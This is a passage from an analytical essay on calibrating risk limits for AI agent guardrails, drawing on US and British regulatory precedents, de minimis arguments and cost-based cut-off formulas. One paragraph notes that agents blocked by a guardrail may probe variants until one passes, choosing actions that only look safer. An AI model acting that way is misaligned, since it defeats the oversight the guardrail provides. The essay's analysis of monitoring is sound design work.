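| Acrylonitrile in workplace air (OSHA, 1980s) | 39 in 1,000 per working life | 1 in 26 |

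The highest of these risks is 39,000 times the lowest. Some of the differences have sensible explanations. PCBs were already everywhere, removing them was expensive, and the FDA thought people benefited from eating fish. Agencies also assumed that workers, because they were paid, would accept more risk than the public. The World Health Organization did not explain how it chose its figure for drinking water.

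### The benzene decision

Workplace limits were so much looser partly because of what was feasible and partly because of the U.S. Supreme Court. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court struck down the new standard in 1980 because OSHA had looked at what industry could achieve but had not first found a significant risk.

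Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, explained "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapour with 2% benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well want to reduce it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability.

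The risk in the case seems smaller when expressed as a count of deaths than as a lifetime risk for each worker. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to about 1 in 2,000 for each worker, which is half of Stevens's example of a risk worth reducing. The court did not say whether such a finding would have been enough, because OSHA had not relied on one.

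Only three of the nine justices joined the part of the opinion containing the two examples. Even so, one in a thousand became the usual reference point for workplace cancer risk. Like Mantel and Bryan's example, it began as an illustration and became something close to a standard. The National Research Council found that OSHA had not regulated other workplace carcinogens below that level of risk, largely because going lower was not technically feasible.

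### The vinyl chloride ruling and EPA's two steps

EPA had also been setting limits by what industry could achieve. Its rule for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, required plants to use the best available technology as long as the cost was not grossly disproportionate. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the judges asked EPA's lawyer about a hypothetical pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer said EPA could set the limit at 99 if going lower was not feasible or cost far too much. The court found that EPA had based its decision on feasibility instead of health, and sent the rule back.

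The court left the numbers to EPA but told it to start by deciding what level of emissions was "safe", looking only at health. A safe level could still carry some risk, and EPA could consider what risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". EPA should then add an "ample margin of safety" to allow for scientific uncertainty, and at this step it could consider cost and feasibility.

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a rule on benzene, uses two risk levels. The agency first estimates the lifetime cancer risk to an imaginary person who breathes the highest concentration near a plant, 24 hours a day for 70 years. It normally presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for this person is acceptable. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, taking cost into account.

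Before settling on this approach, EPA considered three simpler tests. One allowed a total of one cancer case a year, and the others limited the most exposed person's risk to 1 in 10,000 or to one in a million. EPA rejected all three as decisive tests because a limit on individual risk can still allow many cancers if enough people breathe the pollutant, and a limit on total cases can still allow a serious risk to a few people living next to the plant. EPA therefore treats 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark rather than "a rigid line". It can reject a lower risk if the other evidence is bad enough, and it gives more weight to an estimate for a known human carcinogen than to the same estimate for a chemical with only limited evidence from animals.

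EPA's decisions on two sources of benzene show how this works. One source was plants that make ethylbenzene and styrene, two chemicals used in plastics. Their emissions posed a cancer risk of 2 in 100,000 to the most exposed person, and EPA expected them to cause one cancer nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1%. EPA did not require them because each cancer avoided would have cost more than $6 billion.

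Benzene storage tanks posed a greater risk, with the highest individual risk between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. EPA required controls that would reduce it to 3 in 100,000. Before the vinyl chloride ruling, the agency had declined to regulate these tanks, partly because stricter rules might have closed plants.

### What agencies did in 132 decisions

Officials may announce one limit and act on another, so Travis, Richter and colleagues, in *Cancer risk management* (1987), examined 132 decisions about carcinogens in which a federal agency had estimated the risk before deciding whether to regulate. Where possible, they recorded the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected number of cancers in that population. They used the agencies' estimates uncorrected, even though these tended to be too high, because they wanted to know how officials had responded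 to those estimates.

Agencies regulated every chemical with an individual risk above 4 in 1,000. Except in one FDA decision, they did not act on risks below one in a million. The upper level is 4,000 times the lower, so many chemicals fell between them.

Agencies tolerated higher individual risks when they expected fewer cancers in total. They never acted on an individual risk below 1 in 10,000 when the expected number was small, but tolerated only about one in a million when the whole country was exposed. For example, radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants gave the most exposed neighbours a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000, but EPA declined to regulate them because so few people lived close enough to be affected. EPA acknowledged that it might well have decided otherwise if it had considered only the risk to those neighbours.

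Agencies decided most of the remaining cases based on cost. Travis and colleagues had cost figures for 23 chemicals. In the middle range of risk, agencies regulated only when saving a life cost less than about $2 million. Above the upper level, they regulated regardless of cost.

This pattern is surprisingly neat for agencies working under different laws, but it comes mostly from one period. Travis and colleagues worked out the effect of population size from decisions that largely reflect the Reagan administration's preferences, since only six were made before 1980. Before 1980, agencies had generally agreed on one in a million as the negligible level, however many people were exposed. The review also cannot show that the agencies were right.

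*Determining an acceptable level of risk* (Travis and Hattemer-Frey, 1988) found that 70% of the carcinogens it examined still had an estimated lifetime risk above one in a million after regulation, and 30% had a risk above one in 10,000.

### Two limits and a duty to reduce risk between them

British regulators publish an upper and a lower limit on risk and say what a company must do when a risk falls between them. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that the government explain which nuclear risks it considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, published its first explanation in February 1988. HSE later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

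*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the current nuclear figures. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between the two, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth.

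HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes what companies must show at sites that handle dangerous chemicals. Above the upper limit, a company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Between the limits, it must make a case specific to its site, with more detail for higher risks. Below the lower limit, where the risk is broadly acceptable, it can usually rely on established codes and good practice, but it must still show that these are up to date and relevant.

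The British limits look like the American ones, but they cover a year rather than a lifetime. Over 70 years, a risk of one in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 14,000, which is close to the highest risk that EPA normally accepts for the most exposed person. The comparison is rough because the British figures are for deaths and EPA's are for cancers. Still, a risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable could be about 70 times the FDA's limit for residues in meat.

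A single limit would be simpler than two, but it causes problems whether it is strict or loose. A strict limit makes companies spend heavily to remove tiny risks, which was Kelly's objection, and a loose one gives a company just below it no reason to improve. Two limits avoid both problems but leave many decisions to judgement. A company that wants to avoid an expensive improvement can argue that the improvement is not reasonably practicable, and someone has to be able to tell whether that is true.

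### What a guardrail designer can borrow

The invented service's harm budget of 10 serious harms a year is already an upper limit. Suppose the operator adds a lower limit of 1. If it expects more than 10 harms, it has to tighten the guardrail or take tools away from the agent, even if customers complain. If it expects fewer than 1, it only has to keep its existing protections working and up to date. Between 1 and 10, it should look for improvements whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

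Suppose the operator expects 6 harms a year. An extra check on payments would prevent 2 of them and cause 5,000 needless blocks, or 2,500 for each harm prevented. A stricter rule on deleting files would prevent 1 more harm but cause 2 million needless blocks. The payment check is probably worthwhile unless the blocks are very disruptive, but the deletion rule almost certainly isn't. If the operator had only the budget of 10 harms a year to go by, it would have no reason to consider either, because it already expects fewer than 10.

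The operator should also set the upper limit before asking what its guardrail can achieve. An operator that buys the best guardrail available and calls the result acceptable repeats EPA's mistake with vinyl chloride. With the error rates measured for Anthropic's two-stage guardrail, the invented service would have 1,700 serious harms a year. Even if no one could do better at the time, that would be 170 times the budget, and the operator should restrict what the agent can do.

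EPA's concern for the most exposed person applies here too. If the service has 10,000 customers, 10 harms a year give each customer an average annual risk of 1 in 1,000. But if all 10 harms are wrong payments, and only 100 customers let their agents make payments, each of those 100 has a risk of about 1 in 10. The operator should set a limit for the most exposed customers as well as for the total.

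Regulators' limit of one in a million cannot simply be applied to each AI action. At 100 million actions a year, it would allow 100 serious harms a year. The regulators' figures also refer to cancer or death, and they are often compared with estimates that deliberately overstate the risk, so the true risk is likely to be lower. EPA, for example, estimates the risk to a person who breathes the most polluted air for 70 years. A guardrail's estimates may instead be too low, in which case the same limit would allow more harm than it appears to. Limits also vary widely within engineering, depending on what they measure. Koessler and colleagues note that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per hour of flight.

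Koessler and colleagues wrote about the larger decision of whether a company should develop or release a powerful AI model. They recommend that companies define risk limits but use them only to inform such decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. Setting a limit makes it harder to change what counts as acceptable after seeing the results, but it also gives people a reason to produce low estimates. EPA also declined to treat its benchmark as a rigid line.

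A guardrail must act too quickly for this kind of judgement. The operator's staff can exercise it each year, when they review harms and needless blocks to decide whether to change the cut-off. They should also record why they chose each limit and what it was meant to cover. Otherwise a limit chosen for file deletions may later be applied to payments, after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it.

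## Justifying the limit: negligible risk, comparison and cost

An operator that announces a harm budget of 10 a year should expect to be asked why it isn't 5 or 50. Regulators usually justify a limit by arguing that the remaining risk is too small to count, that it is no worse than a risk people already live with, or that reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. The small size of a risk can be a good reason to spend less effort on it, but it is a poor defence of a limit. Comparison with an existing risk works only if that risk does not get worse over time. Weighing costs gives the most definite answer, including a formula for the cut-off, so an operator should probably start there, as long as it knows what the formula leaves out.

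### Risks too small to count

The de minimis principle holds that a decision-maker may ignore a risk if it is small enough. Ignoring a risk means leaving it out of the decision, which is different from weighing it against the benefits and accepting it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, illustrate acceptance with a medicine that has a high risk of side effects, which a patient may accept because the expected benefit is large.

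Anyone who uses the de minimis principle has to say how small a risk must be to count as negligible. In *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002), the philosopher Peterson rejected three answers, including the two described here. The first is that a man-made risk is negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But radon, a radioactive gas, occurs naturally and is still dangerous, and some risks have no natural counterpart. The second is that a risk is negligible if nobody could tell afterwards whether it had done any harm. Peterson responded with an example from another philosopher, Hansson, in which different substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. If almost nobody would otherwise die of the cause involved, doctors can identify the victims. If 10% of people would die of it anyway, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation,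 even though the substance has killed just as many people.

The third answer is a fixed number, such as one in a million. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore that risk but not a risk 0.001% larger. Peterson thought the limit was vague, so that nobody can say exactly where it lies, but a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly below it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even this depends on how many people bear the risk. In a world of 10<sup>20</sup> people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would kill about 100 million.

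Their main objection is that whether a risk counts as negligible depends on how it is divided. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one in a million chance of death, and 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide separately whether to allow it. In any one town the chance that somebody dies is about 0.1%, which the council may reasonably call negligible. If every council allows the chemical for this reason, about 10 people will die. An operator could likewise make a budget of 10 harms a year look smaller by stating it as 1 in 100,000 per session, or 1 in 10 million per action, in the invented service.

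Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no real regulator could solve this by applying the principle to the whole population at once, because the regulator would have to add up the chemical's effects on everyone, now and in the future, together with those of other chemicals that companies may introduce later. This would also defeat the principle's purpose, which was to save work. AI developers have hardly begun to add up risks in this way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and often don't address the total.

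Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is small enough to ignore, the paints count as equally good, but the paint without the risk is obviously better.

Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes that when two options come out equal, the decision-maker can bring the ignored risks back in to break the tie. Smith also gives a reason for ignoring some risks that doesn't depend on saving effort. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two shops, and the road to the nearer, cheaper one runs closer to some diplomatic buildings. Taking that road adds a minute chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. The loss would be so vast that, even multiplied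 by this minute chance, it could outweigh the differences in distance and price and send the shopper to the other shop. Smith thinks a reasonable person can ignore this risk.

Smith would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the event is, meaning how much special explanation it would need given the evidence. A high radon level in a batch of building material would need special explanation if the batch had passed a thorough test, but not if all anyone knows is that such materials usually release little radon. Similarly, a confirmed backup of a folder is a good reason for an agent to ignore the danger of deleting it, but the fact that most delete commands are harmless is not. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject Smith's version too. They hold that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks, and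 they disagree with Smith about the shopper's choice.

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, traces the difficulty to the standard theory of rational choice, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An outcome counts for less as it becomes less likely, but it never suddenly stops counting. An official with perfect reasoning and unlimited time would therefore not need a negligible level, but real officials do because they cannot consider everything. For example, an analyst could fit endlessly many curves to one set of animal results and has to drop the least plausible. Adler concludes that some negligible levels may be justified as shortcuts, but that nobody has a good method for telling which.

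Others are less critical of de minimis rules. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected such a rule to be helpful or harmless in most cases, but warned that the level of risk people really ignore can drift far from the stated one. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as useful in practice, and consider uncertainty about a risk as well as its probability. Considering uncertainty doesn't remove the adding-up problem, however. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already pointed out that the problem returns at every level of uncertainty for which someone sets a threshold.

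An operator can therefore cite negligible risk to justify letting some actions skip review, but not to justify the limit itself. OpenAI, for example, lets routine actions skip the reviewer if they stay inside the sandbox. Such an exemption is sensible if somebody regularly samples the skipped actions and adds any harms found to the yearly total.

### One person's risk and everyone's

Many official limits apply to the risk to a single person. Adler lists several American examples, including an FDA limit for someone who eats more of an additive than 90% of consumers do. He objects that such limits don't depend on how many people are exposed. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* illustrates the problem with a risk of death of one in a million a year. If 1,000 people bear this risk, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year, but if 230 million do, roughly the American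 population in the early 1980s, it is 230. A limit on individual risk would be the same in both cases, although saving 230 lives deserves more effort.

The argument for individual limits is about fairness. A person who faces a high risk of serious harm has a strong complaint against whoever imposed it, and that complaint is just as strong when few others share the risk.

*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* recommends individual limits where some people face high risks, but warns that these limits misdirect effort where many people each face a small risk. An agent service can easily have customers in both positions, which is another reason to limit both measures.

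### Comparison with a baseline

The FDA compared its one-in-a-million limit with the risk of dying in a motor accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission derived a limit from such a comparison. As Adler describes it, the average person near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, which works out at 1 in 2 million a year.

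Such comparisons help people grasp a small number, but they don't show that the number is acceptable. People put up with the danger of driving because they want to get somewhere and have some control over the car. Another oddity of the nuclear goal is that the permitted risk from reactors would double if ordinary accidents became twice as common.

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related idea that allows one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much. An operator could use it to accept 3 more wrong payments a year in return for 4 fewer leaks. The total number of incidents would fall, but the customers who lost money would not be the ones protected from leaks.

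The natural baseline for a guardrail is what a person would have done. At the detection rates in Anthropic's study of paid testers, human reviewers would let through about 8,640 of the invented service's 10,000 dangerous actions a year, and the guardrail would let through about 1,100. That is a strong argument for using the guardrail instead of human reviewers, but it doesn't justify 1,100 serious harms. Agents may also take far more actions than the people they replace. If staff used to take 10 million such actions a year and agents now take 100 million, there will be five times as many harms even if the rate of harm per action is halved.

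AI companies call the difference between a system's risk and some baseline its marginal risk. If the chance of a certain attack would be 3% without a new model and 4% with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider assessing marginal risk sensible in general, partly because a difference is easier to measure than a total. The baseline may be human performance, the technology of some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

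Critics object mainly to comparisons with competitors' models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks included such comparisons. Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to press the US government to act. OpenAI could make a similar adjustment under its policy if it announced the change publicly, stayed more protective than the other developer and judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

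The reasoning is partly sound for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, protecting a second may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may do more damage with both. The company also has to judge a rival's safeguards without seeing most of them. The reasoning fails almost completely for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users exposed. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Most harms in the invented service would be accidents, so the operator cannot justify carelessness with customer files by pointing to a careless rival.

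A baseline that moves can make almost any system look acceptable. Suppose an operator updates its guardrail four times a year and approves each version if it allows at most 5% more harm than the last. After five years, a service that began with 10 serious harms a year could have 26, even though no single update looked alarming. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the same drift across the industry when developers compare new models with the riskiest ones already available. It also found that developers often fail to say which baseline they use. Comparing every model with the technology of 2023 would at least reveal the drift. An operator can do the same by keeping its first year's figures as the baseline, but it still needs a limit on total harm, since the first year's level may already have been too high.

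### A cut-off from two costs

The third defence puts a price on both kinds of error. Let L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and let c be the cost of blocking a harmless one. (In Bengio and colleagues' rule, c stood for the cut-off itself.) If the guardrail allows an action with probability p of harm, the expected loss is p × L. If it blocks the action, there is a probability of 1 − p that the action was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Blocking is worthwhile when

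p × L > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (c + L) > c, and therefore

p > c ÷ (c + L)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. If a false block costs $10 and a harm costs $10 million, the cut-off is 10 ÷ 10,000,010, or almost exactly one in a million. Regulators often use the same figure, but the match is a coincidence, as the table shows.

| Cost of a false block | Cost of a harm | Cut-off |
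|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $10 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| $100 | $10 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 | $10 million | about 1 in 10 million |
| $10 | $1 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 | $100 million | about 1 in 10 million |
| $100 | $100 million | about 1 in 1 million |

When L is much larger than c, the cut-off depends only on their ratio, so a tenfold error in either cost moves it about tenfold, and errors by the same factor in both cancel out. For minor harms, the cut-off can be high. If overwriting a scratch file costs $20 and a false block costs $10, the guardrail should allow the action unless the chance of harm is above 1 in 3.

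Under this rule, every risk counts, however small, whereas the de minimis principle treats sufficiently small risks as zero. A one-in-a-million risk is worth taking if avoiding it costs $100, but not if avoiding it costs $1.

The rule can also require a service to block every action. With the error rates of Anthropic's cautious first stage, the invented service would allow 660 dangerous actions and about 91.5 million harmless ones, so an allowed action would have about a 1 in 139,000 chance of causing serious harm. If each harm costs $10 million, the expected loss is $72 for an action worth $10. Unless the operator had another way to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, it should block them all or, more realistically, take the dangerous tools away from the agent. Allowing the actions would break even only if the average serious harm cost about $1.4 million.

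### What strict limits have cost

The best evidence on the effects of ignoring costs comes from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) quotes Stephen Breyer's account of a dispute over a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Spending another $9.3 million would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there.

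Viscusi and Hamilton studied 150 sites where EPA chose a clean-up in 1991 or 1992. EPA based its decisions on the risk to one potentially exposed person, who might be an imaginary future resident. People lived on only 14 of the sites, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*. By EPA's method, 126 of 145 sites carried an individual cancer risk of at least 1 in 10,000. When Viscusi and Hamilton counted the people exposed under current land use, they expected 731 cancers over 30 years, 652 of them at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. Only ten sites had one or more expected cases.

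The median clean-up cost per cancer averted was $384 million. For comparison, economists estimate the value of a life from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Someone who wants $500 more a year to face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is in effect valuing a life at $5 million. Cleaning up only the sites that cost less than $100 million per cancer averted would still have prevented 726 of the 731 cases, for roughly $600 million of the $2.2 billion total. *How costly is “clean”?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) also reports that clean-up would prevent less than a tenth of a cancer at most of the sites.

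The programme looks worse by the median than by the average. The average is about $3 million per cancer averted ($2.2 billion divided by 731), which is reasonable, but almost all of the benefit came from a few sites. An operator that reviewed its own needless blocks could find the same pattern, with one rule preventing most of the harm and a dozen others mainly annoying people.

Katherine Probst reviewed the pair's later book on the same sites in *The Superfund Debate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). She objected that they had compared the whole cost of each clean-up with only one of its benefits. At old mines, for example, the main worry is often damage to the nervous system from lead. She also thought that counting cases would mean neglecting pollution that harmed only a few people. In her view, choosing between individual and total risk is a value judgement that calculation cannot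 settle.

According to the 1997 figures, limiting clean-ups to sites that cost less than $100 million per cancer averted would still have protected about 100,000 of the 113,000 nearby residents exposed to unsafe levels of other poisons. It would have protected the environment much less, because only four of the 21 sites where environmental damage was a reason for clean-up fell below that limit. Probst therefore seems right about what the calculations omit, but this objection doesn't show that the most expensive clean-ups were worthwhile.

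### Where the formula fails

The formula works only if L is finite. As L grows, the cut-off approaches zero, and a guardrail that counted the full loss from any possible catastrophe would block everything, just as Smith's shopper could never drive past the diplomatic buildings. At $1 trillion a harm and $10 a false block, the cut-off is 1 in 100 billion, and nobody can estimate p that precisely. Averaging over many actions is also misleading when a loss would destroy the customer's business or kill someone, because the victim does not benefit from the savings on the other actions. Banning the few actions that could credibly cause such a loss is usually better than setting a very small cut-off.

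The two costs may also fall on different people. The customer waits when the guardrail blocks a harmless action, but a leak may hurt someone who has never used the service. An operator that counts only the $100,000 it would pay in compensation, when the real damage is $10 million, will set a cut-off of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Judge Williams has defended weighing costs against benefits by arguing that nearly everyone benefits overall across many decisions. Adler, who also supports the method, finds this defence problematic. The defence is weakest for outsiders, who bear some of the agent's risks and get none of its help. Some of them may also have rights that no saving to customers can outweigh, such as a patient's right to keep medical records private.

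Finally, the formula depends on an accurate p. If the guardrail estimates the risk of an action at 1 in 2 million when it is really 1 in 20,000, it will accept an expected loss of $500 to avoid a $10 delay. Lowering the cut-off a hundredfold would correct this error if every estimate were too low by the same factor, but if some are too low and others too high, it will mostly add false blocks.

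## From a yearly harm budget to a limit on each action

An operator sets its harm budget for a year, but a guardrail decides on one action at a time. Dividing the budget by the number of actions in the year gives a cut-off that keeps expected harm within the budget, as long as the guardrail estimates risks accurately. This cut-off is usually much stricter than necessary, and an operator that knows how much risk different actions carry can relax it. But at almost any cut-off, a guardrail that judges each action in isolation will miss actions that are dangerous only in combination.

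### Per lifetime, per launch or per action

A risk limit of one in a million needs to specify the period or activity it covers. The FDA's one in a million limit for drug residues in meat covers a lifetime. The US rules for commercial rockets, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limit each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million per launch. Suppose someone lives near a site that launches once a week and faces the maximum risk every time. Their risk is about 1 in 19,000 a year and about 1 in 275 over 70 years, which is more than 3,600 times the FDA's limit.

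The rocket rules also limit the expected number of casualties among the whole public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. At that limit, 200 launches a year would cause one casualty every 50 years on average. With 2,000 launches, it would be one every five years, without any launch breaking the rule. IAASS, an international association for space safety, recommends the same limit per launch but starts from a yearly target of keeping the risk to people on the ground three times lower than the risk from conventional aviation. Operators of agents should also start from a yearly figure, because the number of actions can grow quickly and a fixed limit per action would let the harm grow with it.

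The table shows what a limit of one in a million would allow in the invented service, assuming it has 10,000 customers.

| One in a million per | Number in a year | Expected serious harms |
|---|---:|---|
| Action | 100 million | 100 a year |
| Session | 1 million | 1 a year |
| Customer per year | 10,000 | 1 in 100 years |
| Year, for the whole service | 1 | 1 in a million years |

### The cut-off that guarantees the budget

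Suppose the guardrail allowed all 100 million actions, and each carried a risk just under the cut-off. The expected number of harms would be just under 100 million times the cut-off. To keep it to 10, the operator needs

cut-off = 10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 10 million

At this cut-off, the expected harm stays within the budget whatever the mix of actions, because there are at most 100 million allowed actions and each has a risk below 1 in 10 million. This holds even if the harms have a common cause, since expected numbers add up whether or not events are independent. However, the risk estimates must be accurate. A guardrail whose probabilities are wrong by several percentage points cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 1,000.

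Most actions come nowhere near the cut-off. An agent spends much of its time reading files and searching, which rarely hurts anyone. The true expected harm is the sum of the risks of all the allowed actions, so the operator can work it out only if it knows roughly how many actions there are at each level of risk. Here is an invented breakdown for the invented service:

| Kind of action | Number a year | Risk of each | Expected harms if allowed |
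|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading and searching | 99,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 |
| Editing files that have backups | 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 3 |
| Sending files to known partners | 80,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| Actions with clear warning signs | 20,000 | about 1 in 2 | about 10,000 |

A cut-off of 1 in 10 million allows only the reading and searching. The expected number of harms would be about 1 a year, but the guardrail would block a million actions, most of them ordinary edits. Raising the cut-off to 1 in 100,000 allows the edits too. Expected harms rise to about 4 a year, still well within the budget, and blocked actions fall to 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the guardrail would also allow the transfers to partners, and expected harms would rise to about 12 a year, which exceeds the budget.

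The operator can therefore make the cut-off a hundred times looser, but only as long as the breakdown remains accurate. The estimate for edits is hard to check, because a risk of 1 in 300,000 means only three expected harms in 900,000 edits. If customers began to make four times as many edits, the expected number of harms would rise from 4 to 13 with no change in the guardrail.

Agents can also change the breakdown. If an agent responds to each block by trying slightly different actions until one is allowed, many of the allowed actions will have risks just below the cut-off, and the yearly harm will approach the ceiling. OpenAI's reviewer tells blocked agents to find a safer path, but the agents may find one that only looks safer.

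The breakdown also depends on how well the guardrail separates dangerous actions from safe ones. A guardrail with no information would have to give every action the average risk of 1 in 10,000, so a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would block everything. The invented breakdown assumes a guardrail that puts nearly all the dangerous actions in the last row. With Anthropic's two-stage guardrail, 1,700 of the dangerous actions would be among those that look safe.

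### How risk builds up over a task

A customer cares about the whole task, which may take many steps. If each step has a 10% risk of harm, the agent has a 90% chance of getting safely through one step, an 81% chance of getting through two, and a 7% chance of getting through 25. The chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup> ≈ 93%

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives this calculation and also describes a simulated game of up to 25 moves. In that game, a 10% cut-off led to frequent harm even when the guardrail had the true probabilities.

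For small risks, the chance of at least one harm is almost exactly the risk per step multiplied by the number of steps. In the invented service, a session of 100 actions at 1 in 10 million each has a risk of 1 in 100,000. This multiplication doesn't give a valid probability for large risks, since 25 steps at 10% each would give 250%. The result is instead the expected number of harms, 2.5 per task, if the agent continues after each one.

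The simplest way to control the total is to give each session an allowance and divide it equally among the steps. A budget of 10 harms over 1 million sessions allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 per session. If a session has 100 steps, the limit is 1 in 10 million per action. The method is safe because the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the steps' risks.

Equal division wastes much of the allowance. Suppose a session consists of 99 file reads, each with a risk of 1 in a billion, and one payment with a risk of 1 in 200,000. The total risk is about half the session's allowance, yet the guardrail blocks the payment because its risk is 50 times the limit for one action. A ten-step session can use at most a tenth of its allowance.

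A running balance avoids this waste. The guardrail subtracts the risk of each action from the session's allowance and blocks any action whose risk exceeds what remains. In the example, it would allow the payment. But the balance may run out when the agent needs to do something important, such as restoring customers' access after maintenance. An agent could also get a fresh allowance by starting a new session, so the operator still needs to track total risk for each customer and for the whole service.

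### Dividing a limit in aviation and spaceflight

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic aircraft failure came from dividing a total limit equally among possible failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recounts that British officials working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They found it impractical to check this by analysing every hazard and adding up the results, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each a hundredth of the total limit.

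The number 100 was only an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such failures, each at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA still uses the one-in-a-billion figure because it has worked acceptably in service, but doesn't rely on it alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts it at one in a billion is not enough. The FAA also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

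The same agency stopped using equal division for rockets. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) describes the old rule, which allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. A rocket with 45 from debris and none from the other two would have failed, although its total was half of the 90 allowed across all three. The new rule sets one limit of 100 per million for the three hazards combined.

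The agency expected the change to save between $8.3 million and $16.7 million, mostly by avoiding waivers and delays. Some of the expected savings came from a looser limit rather than from pooling. The combined limit rose from 90 to 100, and because the agency also began rounding to one significant figure, a launch with a total of 149 could now pass.

Launch and re-entry from orbit each have their own budget because they are separate events, and the operator can check the vehicle before bringing it down. A suborbital flight has one budget for the whole trip because the rocket doesn't reach orbit and must come down within minutes. An agent service could likewise give an agent a new budget after a person has reviewed its work, but not just because the agent has opened a new session.

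Separate budgets can leave gaps. ACTA, a company that commented on the rule, pointed out that neither budget covered a vehicle that broke down in orbit and later fell back out of control. The FAA agreed but said the law allowed it to license only deliberate re-entries. An agent that runs out of allowance halfway through a job may leave a similar gap, because the harm from an unfinished job doesn't belong to any action the guardrail allowed.

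### Two thresholds, and the risk of doing nothing

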